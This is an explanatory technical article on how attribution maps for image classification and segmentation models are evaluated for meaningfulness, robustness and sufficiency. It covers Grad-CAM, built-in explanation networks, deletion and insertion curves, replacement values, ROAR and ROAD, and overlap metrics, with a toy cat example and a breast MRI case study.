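# Evaluating explanations of image classification and segmentation models for meaningfulness, robustness and sufficiency

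## Attribution maps and the three criteria

An attribution map is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a model's prediction. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the image, with the strongest colours on the highest-scoring pixels. Engineers use these maps to learn why a network got a photograph wrong, and a clinician might use one to check that a diagnosis is based on the lesion rather than a mark beside it.

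A wrong attribution map can look as convincing as a right one, so researchers have developed ways to test them. Three criteria cover much of that work. A map is meaningful if it marks the signal relevant to the task, robust if it stays the same when irrelevant things change, and sufficient if the marked pixels alone reproduce the prediction. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) sets out all three, along with a fourth property called alignment.

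### What the models output

An image classifier returns one raw number, called a logit, for each class it was trained to recognize. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. These numbers describe the image as a whole and don't show where in the image anything is.

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. A classifier outputs one score for each class, while a segmentation model outputs an image of scores for each class (Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues, 2024, *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*).

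An attribution map explains a single number, the target score. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the logit of the predicted class, but a segmentation model has a candidate score for each class at every output pixel. The network of Spagnolo and colleagues works on blocks of brain scan that measure 96 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side, so one map per output voxel would mean 884,736 maps per block. They call this impractical, especially for clinicians. The usual solution is to pool the outputs first. In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) add up the logits of one class over a chosen set of pixels, which can be a single pixel, one object or the entire image, and then explain the sum.

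### Maps computed after the fact

Attribution is one kind of explanation, and others include a similar training example or a rule. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution as dividing the credit or blame for one prediction among the input features, which for an image are normally its pixels. They distinguish it from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature in the world.

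Sarpong and Commey mainly argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. Each method must define, for example, what it means for a pixel to be absent or what the prediction is being compared with. Different definitions give different maps, and inspecting the maps more closely can't resolve the disagreement. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

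Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used methods for images, and a good example of a map computed after the fact. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and pick the target score y, normally the logit of the class of interest.
2. Go back to the last convolutional layer. It holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each position. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell, which is how much y would change if that cell's value changed slightly.
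3. Average the gradient over all the cells of each feature map. This gives one weight wₖ per feature map.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ). The ReLU function does the zeroing, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail. In the networks they mainly used, this layer's grids are 14 by 14 cells, so the map is coarse. It can show which animal in a picture counted towards "cat", but not which whiskers did.

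Grad-CAM is appealing largely because it needs no retraining and no change to the network. The map is therefore computed after the network has made its prediction and does not affect that prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte call such explanations rationalizations.

They press the point hardest against methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered copies of the input and fit importance scores to the answers. If two features nearly always occur together, many ways of dividing the credit between them fit the answers about equally well. Worse, a model that nobody designed to produce attributions may not contain any, and then there is nothing for the fitted scores to be an estimate of. Gradients are a peculiar case in their view. They do belong to the model, but they come after the prediction, and it isn't obvious that a gradient should count as an importance score at all. (They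 still chose Grad-CAM as the baseline for their own experiments, because its maps are often good.)

### Maps built into the model

The alternative is to build the map into the computation. Lobet and Chiaromonte's design is the pointwise-interpretable network, or PiNet, whose prediction has the form

prediction = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) · zᵢ

Here x is the input image, a is a constant, and zᵢ is the value of feature i. In the simplest case, the features are the pixels, so z and x are the same image. The coefficients πᵢ(x) form the attribution map. An encoder network condenses the image into an internal code, and a decoder network expands the code into a map with one coefficient per pixel. The model then multiplies the map by the image, pixel by pixel, and adds everything up. Lobet and Chiaromonte call the multiplication the "second look" because the image enters the computation a second time.

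For any one image this is a weighted sum, so a reader can see what each pixel contributed. The model as a whole is far from linear, because the weights change with every image. The contribution of pixel i is πᵢ(x) · zᵢ, not πᵢ(x) alone, so a black pixel with value zero adds nothing to the prediction however brightly the map marks it. Where brightness carries no information, as with cats, which come in all colours, Lobet and Chiaromonte allow a "soft" second look that replaces every zᵢ with one. The prediction is then the sum of the map's values, apart from any constant or scale factor.

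*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) is a direct forerunner of this idea. Its network also produces coefficients that depend on the input and multiplies them by features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola preferred learned features, such as a type of pen stroke, to raw pixels. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that someone then has to label each learned feature, and that these labels are often subjective.

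Whether a map is computed after the prediction or used to make it depends on the network as well as on the method. Grad-CAM generalizes an older method, CAM, which works only on networks that average their last feature maps over all positions and pass the averages straight to the class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues show, by swapping the order of the sums, that the class score in these networks is exactly the average of the CAM map. This is the PiNet formula with a soft second look, on a coarser grid.

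### The cat and the litter box

Lobet and Chiaromonte use the acronym MARS for their four criteria: meaningful, aligned, robust and sufficient. They explain the criteria with a picture of a cat and a litter box, which a model correctly classifies as "cat".

Meaningfulness is how closely the map matches a reference that marks the relevant signal and nothing else. In the example, the reference is the set of pixels that make up the cat, which a person could trace by hand. The litter box may well appear with cats in the training photographs, but Lobet and Chiaromonte count it as spurious, so a map that highlights it is less meaningful.

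Sufficiency is how well the highlighted pixels alone reproduce the original prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte multiply the image by its attribution map, feed the product back into the model and compare the new prediction with the old one. They call this a recursive prediction. If the original prediction was "cat", a map that marks only the tail will probably fail, but one that marks only the head may pass, even though it leaves out most of the animal.

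Robustness has two different meanings. Lobet and Chiaromonte use it to mean context robustness, which a map has if it does not depend on surroundings that it does not highlight. Suppose a map highlights only a cat, but the explainer used the litter box to locate it. If someone masks the box, the map no longer highlights the cat correctly. Lobet and Chiaromonte expect maps without context robustness to generalize poorly. In this example, the explainer may fail on the many images of cats that contain no litter box.

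Other authors use "robustness" to mean something closer to resistance to noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require similar inputs to get similar explanations, and call this stability. Faint noise that doesn't change the prediction shouldn't change the map either. Perturbation stability is a better name because it distinguishes this property from robustness to context. Passing one test is little evidence of passing the other, since faint noise doesn't remove the litter box from the picture.

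### Why alignment has no score

An explanation is aligned if it is a step in computing the prediction, not a reconstruction made afterwards. Lobet and Chiaromonte set three conditions for alignment. The attribution must exist inside the model. The model must compute it before the prediction, then derive the prediction from it by a simple operation, such as a weighted sum. Finally, a person must be able to interpret the features the attribution refers to without ambiguity.

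Anyone who knows the architecture can check these conditions without a test set, and the result is the same before and after training. The distance between a map and the model's own internal attribution would not be a useful score, because it is zero by construction for a PiNet, and an ordinary network may have no internal attribution to measure from.

The conditions leave room for judgement. Lobet and Chiaromonte concede that even a linear model is hard to read when it has very many features, and an image has very many pixels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola doubt that pixels are the right unit, since people understand pictures through strokes and other larger features.

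More basically, it is unclear how much alignment is worth. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that models with built-in explanations should face the same tests as everything else. Their example is attention, which weights the parts of an input. Several researchers had treated attention weights as inherently explanatory, but later papers cast doubt on that.

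The PiNet formula is better justified than attention, because the map determines the prediction through a sum. But this guarantee covers only the last step. The encoder and decoder that produce the map are deep networks, as opaque as any other, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already pointed out that without further constraints a model of this form is no more interpretable than an ordinary deep network. One of Lobet and Chiaromonte's own PiNet variants predicted accurately from maps that looked random. Alignment therefore doesn't replace the other three criteria.

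### The older words

Much of the literature uses a different vocabulary: plausibility, stability and faithfulness. The match with the three criteria is only partial.

Meaningfulness is close to plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an explanation is to people. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) describes plausibility scores for images that count how many of the important pixels fall inside a region that a person has drawn around the object. Measuring meaningfulness against a hand-drawn reference is much the same. Meaningfulness and plausibility differ when the reference doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as with synthetic images whose relevant pixels are known from how the image was built.

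Perturbation stability is the same property that earlier work calls stability. Nielsen and colleagues use *sensitivity* for its opposite, and *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls stability itself *continuity*. That paper pairs it with contrastivity, which requires the explanation to differ when the output does. The pairing is useful because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. Context robustness has no settled older name. Lobet and Chiaromonte present it as an extension of earlier work on models that rely on spurious signals.

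Faithfulness is the hardest of the older terms to match to the three criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg use it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they list sufficiency among the ways to test it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare sufficiency with two other tests. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the highlighted part is deleted, and infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the score when the input changes. They prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is a real but incompletely specified requirement, and that each test specifies it differently. A good sufficiency score is thus evidence of faithfulness in one sense.

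Lobet and Chiaromonte use "faithfulness" even more broadly, to cover all four of their criteria, including meaningfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg would reject this usage because they think tests of faithfulness should not involve human labels. They argue that labels show what the model should have used, and that wrong predictions need explaining as well as right ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg have the better argument on this point. If a network relies on the litter box, a faithful map will show the litter box and get a lower meaningfulness score as a result. A low score can therefore mean a bad map or a good map of a bad model, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The score is still useful as long as readers don't treat it as a measure of the map alone.

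### The toy cat image

A small invented example makes it possible to work the later calculations by hand. The toy cat image has 16 pixels. Two show the cat's head, two its body, two a litter box, and the other ten are background. The model computes

score = 3 (if the head is visible) + 1 (if the body is visible) + 2 (if the box is visible) − 2.5

and outputs "cat" when the score is above 0. A part counts as visible when both of its pixels are intact. The background adds nothing, and it makes no difference where on the grid the parts are. With the full image the score is 3 + 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 3.5, so the model outputs "cat".

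This model is deliberately flawed. It gives the litter box twice as much weight as the cat's body, which a network could learn to do from photographs taken mostly indoors. Nobody could find this flaw in a real network by reading a formula.

Four maps are candidate explanations for the score of 3.5. Each assigns 1 to the pixels it highlights and 0 to the rest.

| Map | What it highlights | Pixels highlighted |
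|---|---|---|
| P | The whole cat: head and body | 4 |
| H | The head | 2 |
| C | The head and the litter box | 4 |
| W | Every pixel, background included | 16 |

P is what a person would draw if asked to trace the cat. H marks the part with the largest term in the formula, and C marks the parts with the two largest terms.

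## Choices to fix before measuring

Before scoring maps like P, H, C and W, a tester has to decide what number the maps explain, what format they come in, what replaces a removed pixel, and which worthless maps to score for comparison. Each choice can change which method scores best. It is best to make these choices before seeing any results, because a tester who has seen them can usually find a combination that favours the method they already like.

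### Logit or probability

A classifier's target score can be the logit of a class or its probability, and the same pixel can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a model with two classes gives an image a logit of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", so the probability of "cat" is 0.73. Uncovering a patch of fur adds 1 to the cat logit and 2 to the dog logit. Both logits are now 3, so the probability of "cat" falls to 0.50. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "weak positive contributor" for a feature that raises a class's logit but lowers its probability.

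The gradients show where the difference comes from. If zⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ its probability, then for any pixel x

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂x)

The probability gradient is proportional to the target class's logit gradient minus a weighted average of the logit gradients of all the classes, so evidence that several classes share tends to cancel. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an example in which Grad-CAM is applied to a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. With the "tiger cat" logit as the target score, the map wrongly highlights the boxer. Using the probability instead can prevent this.

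*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) gives another argument for using probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the logit gradients if that amount varies with the image. Two models that always output the same probabilities can therefore get very different logit maps.

But in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods located a planted trigger better when they explained logits, although the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. The trigger is a pattern that makes the model output a chosen class, so the right answer is known. The formula suggests one possible reason for the advantage of logits. As p_c approaches 1, the bracket approaches zero, so the gradient is small when the model is very confident.

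Whether to use the logit or the probability depends on the question. The logit is better suited to asking what counts as evidence for "cat", and the probability to asking why the model chose "cat" over "dog". In the backdoor benchmark, methods performed consistently whether the evaluation measured changes in logits or probabilities, so the choice may matter more for computing a map than for testing it.

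### Which class

Shanklin and colleagues define the target score as the score of the predicted class and keep that class fixed when the image changes. If a test removes the cat's head and the model switches to a confident "dog", the test should record the drop in the "cat" score, not the model's confidence in "dog".

Some testers track the true class instead of the predicted one. This makes no difference when the model is right, but when it is wrong, they are testing the map against a class the model didn't predict. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring only correctly classified images, but this excludes mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

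Other maps have no target class. Attention rollout works on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. It combines the attention weights of all the layers into one map, which is the same whichever class the user asks about. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use it on bird photographs alongside a version weighted by class gradients. They consider the class-agnostic map informative because each photograph has only one labelled bird. In a picture of a cat and a dog, such a map couldn't separate the evidence for each animal.

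### Signs, scales and thresholds

Many methods give some pixels negative scores. If three pixels score 0.6, 0.1 and −0.8, the third ranks as the most important when the tester takes absolute values and the least important when the tester sets negative scores to zero.

Taking absolute values of the scores generally suits a map of what matters to the prediction, while setting negative scores to zero suits a map of what supports it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values so that methods with signed scores can be compared with methods that produce only positive ones. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) sets negative scores to zero because researchers generally consider them unreliable, and reports that this worked better than keeping them. Colour images need a further rule when a method scores each colour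 channel separately. *FRInGe* (2026) keeps the largest absolute value across the three channels.

The next choice is how to scale the maps. Min-max scaling sets each map's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice, but it gives full contrast even to a nearly flat map with scores between 0.01 and 0.02. Lobet and Chiaromonte instead divide every map by the largest value in the whole test set. This keeps faint maps faint, but a single image with an extreme score then determines the scale for all the others.

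Whether scaling matters depends on the test. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests that use the scores themselves from tests that use only the ranking of the pixels. Stretching a map's scores doesn't change their ranking, so ranking tests give the same result. It can change the result of a recursive prediction, because that test multiplies the image by the scores.

A threshold turns a continuous map into a mask of highlighted pixels. This can substantially change how methods compare, as Lobet and Chiaromonte found on ToyShapes, their synthetic images of geometric shapes. With continuous maps, every PiNet with an adequate decoder marked the relevant pixels considerably better than Grad-CAM. Once they applied the threshold that gave the best score, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with extra techniques, such as averaging several networks, and did better only when training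 included some reference masks.

Lobet and Chiaromonte tuned the thresholds on the test images, which requires reference masks for those images and gives each method's best result. Because a user without masks has to guess the threshold, they also measured how wide a range of thresholds gave good results. For high-quality maps, this range was much narrower for Grad-CAM. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on skin images and found that the choice of a single threshold can reverse their ranking. Aksoy therefore computes intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the area either covers, at every threshold and takes the area under the resulting curve.

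Even with a sensible threshold, one method may highlight far more of the image than another. In the toy example, W contains every pixel in H, so W can't do worse in a test that keeps only the highlighted pixels. Comparing methods at equal area removes this advantage. *What Pixels Are Enough?*, for example, tests sufficiency with each method's top 10% and 20% of pixels.

### Deletion and insertion curves

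Many published comparisons use two curves, deletion and insertion. To draw a deletion curve, a tester ranks the pixels by attribution and replaces them a few at a time, starting with the highest ranked, recording the model's target score after each step until nothing of the original image is left. If the attribution map ranks the pixels the model relies on highest, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good map then makes the score rise early, so the area is large.

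To work through the toy cat image, we need an order for removing pixels, and we have to choose one because the image's maps don't rank the pixels they highlight. The ranking based on C removes the head first, then the litter box, the body and the background. The ranking based on P removes the head first, then the body, the litter box and the background. Each step removes two pixels. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the model's score into a probability of "cat".

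| Pixels removed | Probability, C order | Probability, P order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 6 to 16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With straight lines between the points and a horizontal axis from 0 to 1, the deletion area is 0.21 for C and 0.24 for P. The insertion areas are 0.87 and 0.85. C scores better on both metrics, as it should, because the model gives the litter box more weight than the body. Deletion and insertion do not penalize an explanation for highlighting something that isn't a cat.

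The areas under the insertion curves are close partly because about 70% of each area comes from steps that only restore background. Some testers therefore also report results for the start of the curve. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for instance, scores the first 5% and the first 20% of the removals.

If both tests use the same replacement value, insertion is equivalent to deleting the least important pixels first. Kibria and Lafond use this reversed deletion, for which a larger area under the curve is better. The equivalence fails if the replacement values differ, as in *DEX-AR* (2026), which starts insertion from a heavily blurred image but replaces deleted pixels with the dataset's average pixel value.

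Step sizes also vary. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time, while *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses 128 levels and stops at 90%, so areas under the deletion and insertion curves are rarely comparable across papers. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a method directly on the deletion and insertion scores. Good scores are weaker evidence for such a method than for one that was not trained on them.

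### What replaces a removed pixel

Deletion assumes that replacing a pixel only removes its information. But a photograph covered in black specks is unlike anything in most training sets, and the specks themselves may change the network's score. When the score falls, it's hard to know whether the lost information or the strange image caused it.

The choice of replacement value can substantially change how attribution methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) showed this by scoring more than 15 methods by deletion on over 2,000 photographs, using the same network throughout but different replacements, including fixed values, noise and local averages.

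They also prove that this happens with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose pixel A has value 0.1 and weight 3, and pixel B has value 1 and weight 1. Setting A to zero lowers the score by 0.3 and setting B to zero lowers it by 1, so B matters more. If the tester instead adds random noise that averages 0.5, the score changes by 1.5 on average for A and 0.5 for B, so A matters more. Replacing pixels with zero favours methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value, while adding noise favours plain gradient maps, because they show the weights and only the weights matter in that test. The two tests measure different things, so more data would not settle which method is better.

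Insertion rankings looked far more stable. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal features, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images well outside the training distribution. They conclude that insertion mostly reflects how a model handles unusual images, which explains the stability. Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable measure, but the result still depended on the replacement value.

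The common replacements trade keeping the image natural against removing information. Blur keeps the image more natural, which is why *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* uses it, but it can leave a cat's outline recognizable. Replacements that remove more information produce stranger images. Filling the gap with a generative model can restore the information the test removed if the model being explained relies on the background. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow around them. A good map highlights the snow, but when the test removes it, the generative model fills the gap with more snow.

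One proposed solution is to compute a separate replacement image for each network, chosen so that the input to the network's last layer is zero. This gave a better compromise than the existing options, but it is the least convenient for comparing two networks because each has a different replacement image.

### ROAR and ROAD

An older response is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019 so that the model would be tested on the kind of altered images it was trained on. The tester computes a map for every image in the dataset, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a fixed value, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the maps had found the useful pixels. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

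*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that ROAR's creators acknowledged two drawbacks. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the retrained model isn't the model that the maps explain.

The removed pixels also leave a visible pattern. If the maps for cats leave cat-shaped holes, the new model can learn to recognize the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) identified this leak and proposed ROAD, "remove and debias", to reduce it. ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the outline of the hole much harder to detect. But according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring a map improves its ROAR score, and usually its ROAD score as well, even though blurring adds no information about the model.

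In November 2025, Cai and colleagues gave a different explanation for ROAR's poor results. Suppose pointed ears are strong evidence for "fox" and weaker evidence for "cat". In a fox image, the ears get a high score and ROAR removes them. In a cat image, they may get a negative score, so ROAR leaves them in. Pointed ears then appear only in cat images, and the retrained model can use them to identify cats perfectly. The maps may have described the original model correctly, but they do poorly on ROAR because the removal created a new clue.

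Cai and colleagues found that three gradient-based methods did worse than random under ROAR on three small image datasets. They recommend ranking pixels by absolute value, or keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They also found that retraining only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the time, takes about a hundredth of the compute of full retraining.

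Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, was always the best of the three methods in the keep-the-top versions. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the new tests work, since there are theoretical reasons to favour that method. The argument is partly circular, because they also fill removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, and the linear example above shows how a matching replacement can help a method. Even with this match, integrated gradients did no better than random on one large transformer.

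They make the opposite criticism of ROAD, that a replacement unrelated to a method's own baseline can bias the test against that method. Both concerns seem valid, so there is good reason to report several replacement values. ROAD is still used as one of them, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which reports it beside ordinary insertion and deletion as a check on leakage.

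### A breast MRI case study

Transformers process an image as patches, so a tester can remove a patch more cleanly by blocking attention to it. The model then computes its answer without that patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares this attention masking with three ordinary replacements.

The study used 1,022 breast MRI samples labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier was a transformer that reads a scan as a series of slices. The study tested seven saliency methods: last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Each step removed another 5% of the patches, and the areas were averaged over the three classes.

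These are the deletion areas for the class-specific maps, where lower is better. GMAR is in its L1 version.

| Map | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
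| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the test hardly separates Grad-CAM from random, and their confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the gap between them is 0.176. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random with black masking and clearly better with attention masking.

"Black" here means an intensity of −10 on a standardized scale, darker than anything in the test scans. Confidence spread evenly over three classes would be about 0.333 for each, so values near 0.35 suggest that the first few black patches ruined the prediction regardless of which patches were replaced. Replacing patches with the darkest intensity in the same scan gave a gap of 0.153, almost as large as with attention masking. So the problem was more that the value was outside the scans' intensity range than that it was fixed.

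Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking depends on the replacement, but the top of the table supports this only weakly. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places there, with differences of at most 0.01, well within the uncertainty. The change in the gap to random is much stronger evidence that the replacement matters. GMAR is hard to rank because the paper reports its deletion area as 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another for what should be the same test.

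The study also compares class-specific with class-agnostic maps. Last-layer attention and attention rollout produce the same map for every class, so in a direct comparison Grad-CAM would have extra information. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made class-agnostic versions of the other methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 for random maps. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413, so both now score better than Grad-CAM.

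Knowing the class may explain part of the advantage of class-specific methods, but the class-agnostic versions also used absolute gradients where the originals set negative values to zero. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing the class from the effect of handling negative values differently.

The study covers one model and one task, and the classifier's test accuracy was only 0.57. Poolpol and colleagues correctly argue that each map should reflect what the model does, however accurate the model is, but this doesn't show that the same methods would perform best on a stronger classifier. Low accuracy also makes the choice between predicted and true class matter more, since the two differ for about 50 of the 116 test samples.

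### Control maps

Every evaluation needs a few maps that should score badly. The random row showed that black masking had failed. Without it, 0.347 would have looked like a respectable score.

Each map should at least be compared with a random map, and the comparison should be fair. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) compares each map's curves with random removal on images of handwriting, and changes only the black pixels. If random removal could also change blank paper, almost any map would outperform it. For similar reasons, a coarse map made of large patches needs a random control made of equally large patches.

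Scoring a map that highlights the whole image, like W, can reveal whether a test rewards size. Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar map, Fake-CAM, which is deliberately useless and highlights almost everything. Average Drop, a common score, measures how much the class probability falls when the map masks the image. Fake-CAM hides almost nothing, so the probability barely falls and the score is excellent. Average Gain measures how much the probability rises, and Fake-CAM scores very low on it.

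An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model. Its output can look much like a gradient map because both tend to trace outlines. If an attribution method doesn't outperform an edge detector, its maps may reflect the image rather than the model.

The last control is a soft blob in the centre of every image. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the blob can overlap well with a reference mask even though it doesn't depend on the image's content.

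## Measuring meaningfulness against a reference

To measure meaningfulness, a tester compares the attribution map for each test image with a reference mask and combines the results over the test set. The mask may come from a person who traced the object or, for a synthetic image, from the program that drew the image.

The right mask depends on the question being asked. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that someone looking at a picture of a husky might ask "Why husky?", "Why dog?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Blue eyes and a distinctive fur pattern help answer the first question, while features that all dogs share answer the second. An outline of the whole animal is a rough reference for either. A map that marks only the eyes would score badly against this outline, even if the model chose "husky" because of the eyes.

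### The formulas and what they reward

Let rᵢ be 1 if pixel i is inside the reference mask and 0 if it isn't, and let mᵢ be the map's score for that pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1. Lobet and Chiaromonte define the true detection rate (TDR) and the true abstraction rate (TAR) as

TDR = Σᵢ rᵢ · mᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢ

TAR = Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ) · (1 − mᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)

If the map contains only zeros and ones, TDR is the share of the mask that the map highlights, and TAR is the share of the area outside the mask that the map does not highlight. The detection score is the average TDR over the test set multiplied by the average TAR. Neither average can exceed 1, so a detection score of 0.8 means that both are at least 0.8.

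This guarantee doesn't hold for single images. If a method highlights everything in one image and nothing in the next, both maps are useless, but average TDR and average TAR are both 0.5, so the detection score is 0.25.

Two other common scores use the same overlap but divide it by something else:

IoU = Σᵢ rᵢ · mᵢ / (Σᵢ rᵢ + Σᵢ mᵢ − Σᵢ rᵢ · mᵢ)

share of map mass inside the mask = Σᵢ rᵢ · mᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

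In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel is inside the mask, and the result is the proportion of images with a hit.

For the toy cat image, the reference mask is the cat's four pixels.

| Map | TDR | TAR | Detection score | IoU | Mass inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (whole cat) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H (head) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
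| C (head and litter box) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| W (every pixel) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

C misses the body, so its TDR is 2/4. It also highlights two of the twelve non-cat pixels, those of the litter box, so its TAR is 10/12. The product of the two scores is 0.42. None of these maps has a single highest pixel. If the tester breaks ties at random, the expected result of the pointing game equals the share of mass in the last column.

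The detection score and IoU penalize map H for leaving out the cat's body, but the share of mass and the pointing game don't, because everything it highlights is part of the cat. H should pass if the map only needs to point at the animal, but not if someone plans to use it as an outline.

The detection score also depends on how bright the map is. If every value in P were 0.5 instead of 1, TDR would fall to 0.5 and the detection score would fall too, although the map would still mark exactly the right pixels. The pointing game, the share of mass and rank accuracy would not change. Rank accuracy, another score used in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023), is the share of the map's k highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask.

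### Chance, size and position

A map with no information can still have a detection score well above zero. If a map gives every pixel the same value c, its TDR is c and its TAR is 1 − c, so its detection score is c(1 − c), which has a maximum of 0.25 at c = 0.5. A map that highlights random pixels has the same limit on average.

The chance level for both the share of mass and the pointing game depends on the size of the object. If an object fills 2% of the image, a uniform map puts 2% of its mass on it, and a random peak hits it 2% of the time. A hit rate of 30% would be very good for that object but no better than chance for one that fills 30% of the image.

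The detection score and IoU can also differ widely when the object is small. Suppose an object fills 2% of the image, and a map highlights all of it plus another 10% of the image. TDR is 1 and TAR is 88/98, so the detection score, TDR × TAR, is 0.90, while IoU is 2/12, or 0.17. The falsely highlighted area is small relative to the background, so it barely lowers the detection score, but it is large relative to the object, so it greatly lowers IoU. A radiologist who wants to know roughly where to look might find this map useful because it rules out 88% of the image, but it is a poor outline of the object because it covers six times the object's area.

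Oversized maps are a practical problem for IoU. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, converted the maps of a chest X-ray classifier into boxes and found that the median CAM box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's box. A box of that size can't have an IoU above 1/5.92, or 0.17, even if it covers the radiologist's box completely. Dividing the overlap by the area of the predicted box instead of by the union doesn't raise this limit, and it favours methods that draw smaller boxes.

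Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, corrects for size with a score called the energy lift:

energy lift = log₂ (average map value inside the lesion / average map value in the rest of the breast)

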